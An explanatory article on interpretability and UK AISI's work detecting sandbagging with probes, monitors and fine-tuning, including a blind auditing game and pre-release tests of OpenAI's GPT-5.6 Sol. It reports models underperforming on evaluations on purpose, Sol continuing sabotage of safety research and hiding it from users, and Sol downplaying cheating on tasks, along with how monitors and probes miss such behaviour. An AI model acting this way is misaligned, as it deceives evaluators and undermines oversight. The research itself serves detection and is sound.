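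Marks saw more promise in cases where good labels are impossible to get. A model might answer with what it believes, or with what it thinks the user believes. If the two always agree in the training data, a probe can't learn to tell them apart, but a researcher who understood the model's internals might be able to. Marks thought oversight of this kind accounted for most of interpretability's value, and put only about 35% on discovering problems nobody had anticipated. His group had used SAEs, without any gender labels, to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions. He conceded that deleting gendered words also worked well, so the task had been easier than he thought.

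Bloom seems not to have replied publicly to either the DeepMind results or those of Kantamneni's team. The closest evidence of his view is UK AISI's *Interpretability*, a 2025 list of research topics for the Alignment Project, a research fund. The list has no named author. Bloom's forum page includes the post, but he may only have commented on it, so the list is best read as the institute's view.

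AISI still wanted research on SAEs, including ways to get similar value from them at a fraction of the cost and repairs for the "holes" that Bloom and his co-authors had described. It also proposed trying them on superhuman chess programs and biological models, which may use concepts that no human has. Another proposal concerned models that reason in their activations instead of in words, where dashboards might be of little use because they explain latents by highlighting words. AISI's list begins with lie detection, however, and the introductory reading it recommended for that topic is about linear probes. AISI wanted to improve SAEs for future models while also looking for more immediate uses of white-box methods, which work with a model's internals.

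### Discovery, and the return to neurons

A common defence of SAEs is that the negative tests used them for the wrong task. Kenny Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are better at discovering unknown concepts than at acting on known ones. In the tests above, the researchers already knew they were looking for harmful intent or living rooms. Someone auditing a model for bias may not know which concepts are affecting its answers, in which case they can't train a probe to detect them.

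The negative studies contain some support for this. While comparing latents, the DeepMind team noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless prompts in the training data contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without learning anything about harm. The team corrected the data and doubted that it would have found the problem using linear probes alone. The correction also helped the probes, so the final scores leave out part of what the SAEs contributed.

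Kantamneni and colleagues were less impressed by discoveries of this sort. An SAE latent helped them notice that AI-written texts in one dataset ended in a full stop more often than human-written ones. They then ran an ordinary classifier over 2.8 million tokens of other text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation, which could have led them to the same conclusion without the SAE. SAEs do offer many separate leads at once, often with descriptions already on Neuronpedia, but it is still uncertain whether they find more than simpler methods do.

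Absorption does less harm in this role. Researchers can still use a latent that misses some cases to decide what to investigate, then collect examples and train a probe. The "toxic persona" latent that OpenAI found in an altered GPT-4o was useful in this way. But the original hope of enumerative safety required showing that nothing dangerous remains, and a list of leads can't show that.

Recent work on neurons raises a different doubt about SAEs. Neurons are the units already built into a model's layers, and researchers turned to SAEs largely because they thought most neurons mixed unrelated concepts. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE latents do, and used neurons to trace circuits. They also argue that some neuron-based descriptions of a model can be interpreted,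 which sparsity alone doesn't guarantee.

If this holds for other models, researchers could trace many circuits without the cost, reconstruction errors and absorption that come with training SAEs. They might still want SAEs for the residual stream, the running total that Bloom's GPT-2 SAEs took as input, because it isn't made of these neurons. A single neuron may also cover only part of a concept, so an auditor looking for deception might have to combine many neurons or train a probe.

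## Testing for hidden capabilities at the UK AI Security Institute

By April 2025, Bloom was running AISI's White Box Evaluations team. On his forum profile, he described it as mainly a mechanistic interpretability team, concerned with models that might hide their real goals behind good behaviour. The team's first progress update, in July 2025, was about sandbagging, in which a model conceals its true capabilities during an evaluation.

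AISI tests models for abilities such as hacking, and developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that fails on purpose may therefore be released with too few safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. A model might underperform to serve its own goals. A developer might try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it, or might deliberately train a model to fail.

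Sandbagging well can be difficult. Testers often give a model several attempts and count the best one, so a single lapse could reveal what it can do. A new model that did much worse than its predecessor would also attract attention.

The AI Security Institute's *Why we're working on white box control* explains why the team looked inside models anyway. A deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one, even to someone who reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The chain of thought doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and future models might reason in their activations without writing any of it down.

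Text monitors, which are AI models that check another model's output for problems, have a further weakness in detecting sandbagging. On easy questions, the team's monitor seemed to detect it by identifying wrong answers. But testers care most about questions that earlier models couldn't answer. An older, trusted monitor can't identify wrong answers to those questions, and a monitor as capable as the model being tested might itself be untrustworthy.

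### Probes on two Llama models

For the July experiments, Bloom and his colleague Jordan Taylor instructed Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to underperform on a range of mostly multiple-choice tests. They counted an answer as sandbagging only if the model got the question right without the instruction and wrong with it. They then compared how well a text monitor and a linear probe detected sandbagging. The probe had been trained on true and false statements attributed to honest and dishonest characters, with no examples of sandbagging. The monitor seemed to get worse as the questions got harder, but the probe did very well throughout.

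The team then tested Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, on 78 hacking puzzles that required using programming tools to find a hidden piece of text. It solved 46% of them normally and 26% when told to do badly. On AUROC, the measure of separation used for the Othello probes, the probe scored 97% using the average score in each transcript and 99% using the highest. The text monitor scored 74%, and guessing would score 50%.

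Only 17 transcripts counted as sandbagging, so these percentages are rough. Some of the 17 may have been ordinary failures, since a model that solves fewer than half the puzzles won't necessarily solve the same ones twice.

A high AUROC also doesn't determine what threshold to use. Suppose that ordinary chats score between 0 and 1 on a probe, honest attempts at hacking between 3 and 4, and sandbagged attempts between 5 and 6. The AUROC on the hacking task is perfect, but a tester who sets the threshold using chats will put it near 1 and flag every honest attempt as sandbagged. To set it properly, the tester needs hacking transcripts already known to be honest or sandbagged, which nobody has for a new model.

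Bloom's team set the probe's threshold so that 1% of ordinary chats would trigger it. On the puzzles, the probe caught 88% of the sandbagging and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest transcripts. The team warned that these figures were sensitive to the calibration method, and called its own use of the method "relatively unprincipled". Even a 2% false-positive rate could be a problem if sandbagging is rare. If ten of 1,000 transcripts were sandbagged, the probe would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about 20. Testers might do better by combining scores from many attempts, which the team was investigating.

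Harder tasks explained only part of the problem, because the probes were less reliable on the 70B model even for simple multiple-choice questions, on which it sandbagged at least as much as the 8B model. This may be because larger models represent related concepts more distinctly, so a probe trained on lying is less sensitive to sandbagging. Probes also did worse on models that the team had trained to underperform without being told to in the prompt.

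A commenter on LessWrong questioned what the probes were detecting. A language model carries information from earlier text into its later activations, so a probe may react to the instruction to fail, whether or not the model is going to follow it. The commenter thought this was a strong reason not to put much effort into such experiments. Bloom replied that he was fairly confident the probe had picked up something like lying or wrongness, because it had been trained on a separate set of statements. When the commenter pressed him, Bloom wrote, "I agree I don't have strong evidence here", and said he hadn't expected his interpretation to be contentious. Another reader proposed training a model to ignore the instruction on some questions. If the probe still reacted when the model answered honestly, it would be detecting the instruction.

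AISI also looked for sandbagging in its own past tests, but used a text monitor. The monitor had caught 84% of the examples that researchers created to test it. AISI then ran it on 2,700 records of models working on hacking and autonomy tests between January and March 2025, and it flagged 12. People checked all 12 and judged them false alarms. The monitor could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it, though AISI thought this unlikely for the models of the time.

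### The blind test of December 2025

In the probe experiments, the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. Real testers don't know this, so Taylor and colleagues, with Bloom as last author, ran a blind test. One group prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless a password appeared in the input. A second group of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. They could compare each model with a small one they knew to be honest.

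They first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. After each phase they gave a probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
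| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

They classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. At first they were confident that Cedar was "the only model that should be deployed". Their probabilities were probably too extreme, because to win they had to give every sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging, but most of their verdicts were still wrong.

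Yew was a copy of the small honest model, padded to look bigger. The detectors expected more from a model of its apparent size, so they wrongly found its ordinary mistakes suspicious. An AI agent that helped them read transcripts even treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test as a sign that the model was aiming for half marks to avoid notice.

Probes were arguably the best method available in the first phase. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. The researchers later found that the scores were lower when Cedar received its password, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct. Cedar's input contained no instruction to underperform, so this result partly answers the objection from July. But at noughts and crosses, the probes tended to indicate more deception when Cedar played well than when it blundered.

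The detectors didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. They had checked that a model's scores rose when they asked it to sandbag, but they were still unsure what the probes had learned. Harmless habits of phrasing in Baobab and Oak triggered the probes, and the detectors couldn't distinguish this from real signs of sandbagging. One probe on Oak failed their check, so they rightly ignored it. The threshold problem also recurred, as Maple looked suspicious when they compared it with a small set of ordinary chats, but not when the researchers later used a larger set.

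Training worked better. The detectors fine-tuned a model on one correct example from a test and measured how much its score on that test improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply where it had been sandbagging, and ended up higher than with the password. The detectors ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking test. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, which they thought would have been enough to expose it. The password had raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of the gain from training was probably ordinary improvement.

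Honest models also improved, which made the results hard to interpret. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science test, and the detectors still believed it was sandbagging. Fine-tuning is therefore better at recovering hidden abilities than at showing that a model was hiding them. Recovering them may be enough for a tester who only needs to know what a model can do. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways.

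The method also depends on having a correct example from the right test. Training on other tests helped expose Cedar, which underperformed on many of them, but not Oak, which underperformed only on hacking. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no perfect answer to train on. Outside testers often lack permission to train the models they examine, a serious limitation for a government body. Probes need access to activations but don't change the model.

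The detectors left SAEs out of the blind test because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Once the answers were known, the researchers tried SAEs that the company Goodfire had already published for Llama-3.3-70B, the model from which Cedar and Oak were made. The most active latents included some for programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have suggested that the models were holding back. But the original Llama model's most active latent on the tests was for explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although the model hadn't refused anything. A detector could easily have taken that for sandbagging too.

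Another latent, described as acknowledging possibly incorrect information, was more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary chats. However, it wasn't among the most active latents, and its activity correlated only weakly with how much Cedar was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues were "largely divided" on how much SAEs would have helped. The rules had forbidden the detectors to work out which original models they were examining, so they couldn't have known that Goodfire's SAEs were the right ones. Bloom had pointed out the drawback of SAEs that fit only one model in 2024, and it was a practical obstacle here.

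The password was a stand-in for real sandbagging, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. A model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist fine-tuning, for instance by performing well only when it thinks it is being trained. But it might also have to reason about when and how to fail, and a monitor could read that reasoning. It might also represent its own deception more clearly, which would make it easier for probes to detect. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and all the tests had clear right answers. One group of detectors judged only ten models, including five in an easier practice round, which is too few to estimate how often any method works.

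### From white-box control to model transparency

The team was called White Box Control by July 2025 and Model Transparency by December. "Control" here means safeguards that should work even if a model is acting against its makers. In his 2026 profile, Bloom describes the team's concern as oversight, including auditing models, preventing or detecting scheming, and studying how easily monitors can catch misbehaviour.

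This is a broader job than studying a model's internals, since monitoring can also cover its reasoning or actions. It doesn't show that Bloom has given up on interpretability. He doesn't explain the changes in either profile, and the team was already called Model Transparency when it published the December study, which used both probes and SAEs.

Bloom co-wrote *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a May report that draws on interviews with 25 experts. It describes white-box methods as a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to compensate if other forms of oversight weaken. The AI Security Institute's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists human-interpretable representations among the properties that future systems may lose.

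Bloom's team tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release in July 2026. For details, he referred readers to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which credits the results to AISI as a whole. AISI looked for signs that Sol would sabotage AI safety research and found no confirmed case when it simply gave the model research tasks. When it placed Sol in situations where sabotage had already begun, the model actively continued it in about 1% of runs. In 76% of those cases, Sol reasoned about the sabotage but didn't mention it to the user. Sol sometimes showed signs of knowing that it was in a test, so the low rates of sabotage may not carry over to ordinary use.

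AISI also found that Sol was easier to monitor than earlier models when monitors could read its reasoning, but harder when they could see only its actions or messages. On machine-learning tasks with impossible targets, Sol often played down its cheating to the user while describing it as cheating in its reasoning. Sol could control its reasoning text to some extent, but not well enough to make monitoring useless.

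All these published results are about what Sol wrote and did, not its activations. The system card's sandbagging results came from another organisation, Apollo Research, which also tested behaviour. Sol's accuracy didn't fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer incorrectly.

OpenAI does use Sol's internals to detect harmful content. Classifiers monitor its activations for signs that it is about to produce such content, and can pause the answer while another system checks it. A widely used product therefore uses white-box methods, but to recognise dangerous subjects, which developers can label in advance. That is much closer to the task on which Google DeepMind's linear probe did well than to finding a hidden intention.

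The need for methods that don't rely on a model's own account may be growing. The AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This gives AISI more reason to study models' internals, but it doesn't make the existing methods more reliable.

### Bloom's case for government work

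While recruiting for his team in 2026, Bloom explained why he thought its work was worthwhile, stressing that he was speaking only for himself. In one of the two kinds of future he considered, which he thought might be the less likely, there is strong political will to deal with AI, and governments need to know which norms are good and how to regulate effectively. Britain could then be quite influential, and his team is building the expertise and relationships Britain would need.

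Bloom thinks AISI can make "the good path easier" for AI companies even if political will is weak and the team's work doesn't lead to regulation. It can create pressure for somewhat better solutions by showing that safeguards may not work or by pointing out flaws in a company's argument that its model is safe. He compared this with how METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed a company's report on the risk of sabotage.

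He also thought AISI had good incentives. Its staff can't have significant conflicts of interest, and many of its senior people could work at a leading AI company but have chosen not to. He saw pressures both to overstate and to understate the risks, and thought they roughly cancelled out. His team records its predictions before experiments and asks other people to criticise its results.

Bloom was advertising jobs when he wrote this, but the December study supports what he said about standards. The team published a test in which its own detectors did worse than chance, and released the models so others could try. The claim about incentives is harder to check. AISI relied on OpenAI for early access to Sol, and the system card gives OpenAI's account of what AISI found. An institute that depends on such access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests, even if none of its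 staff want to work for them.
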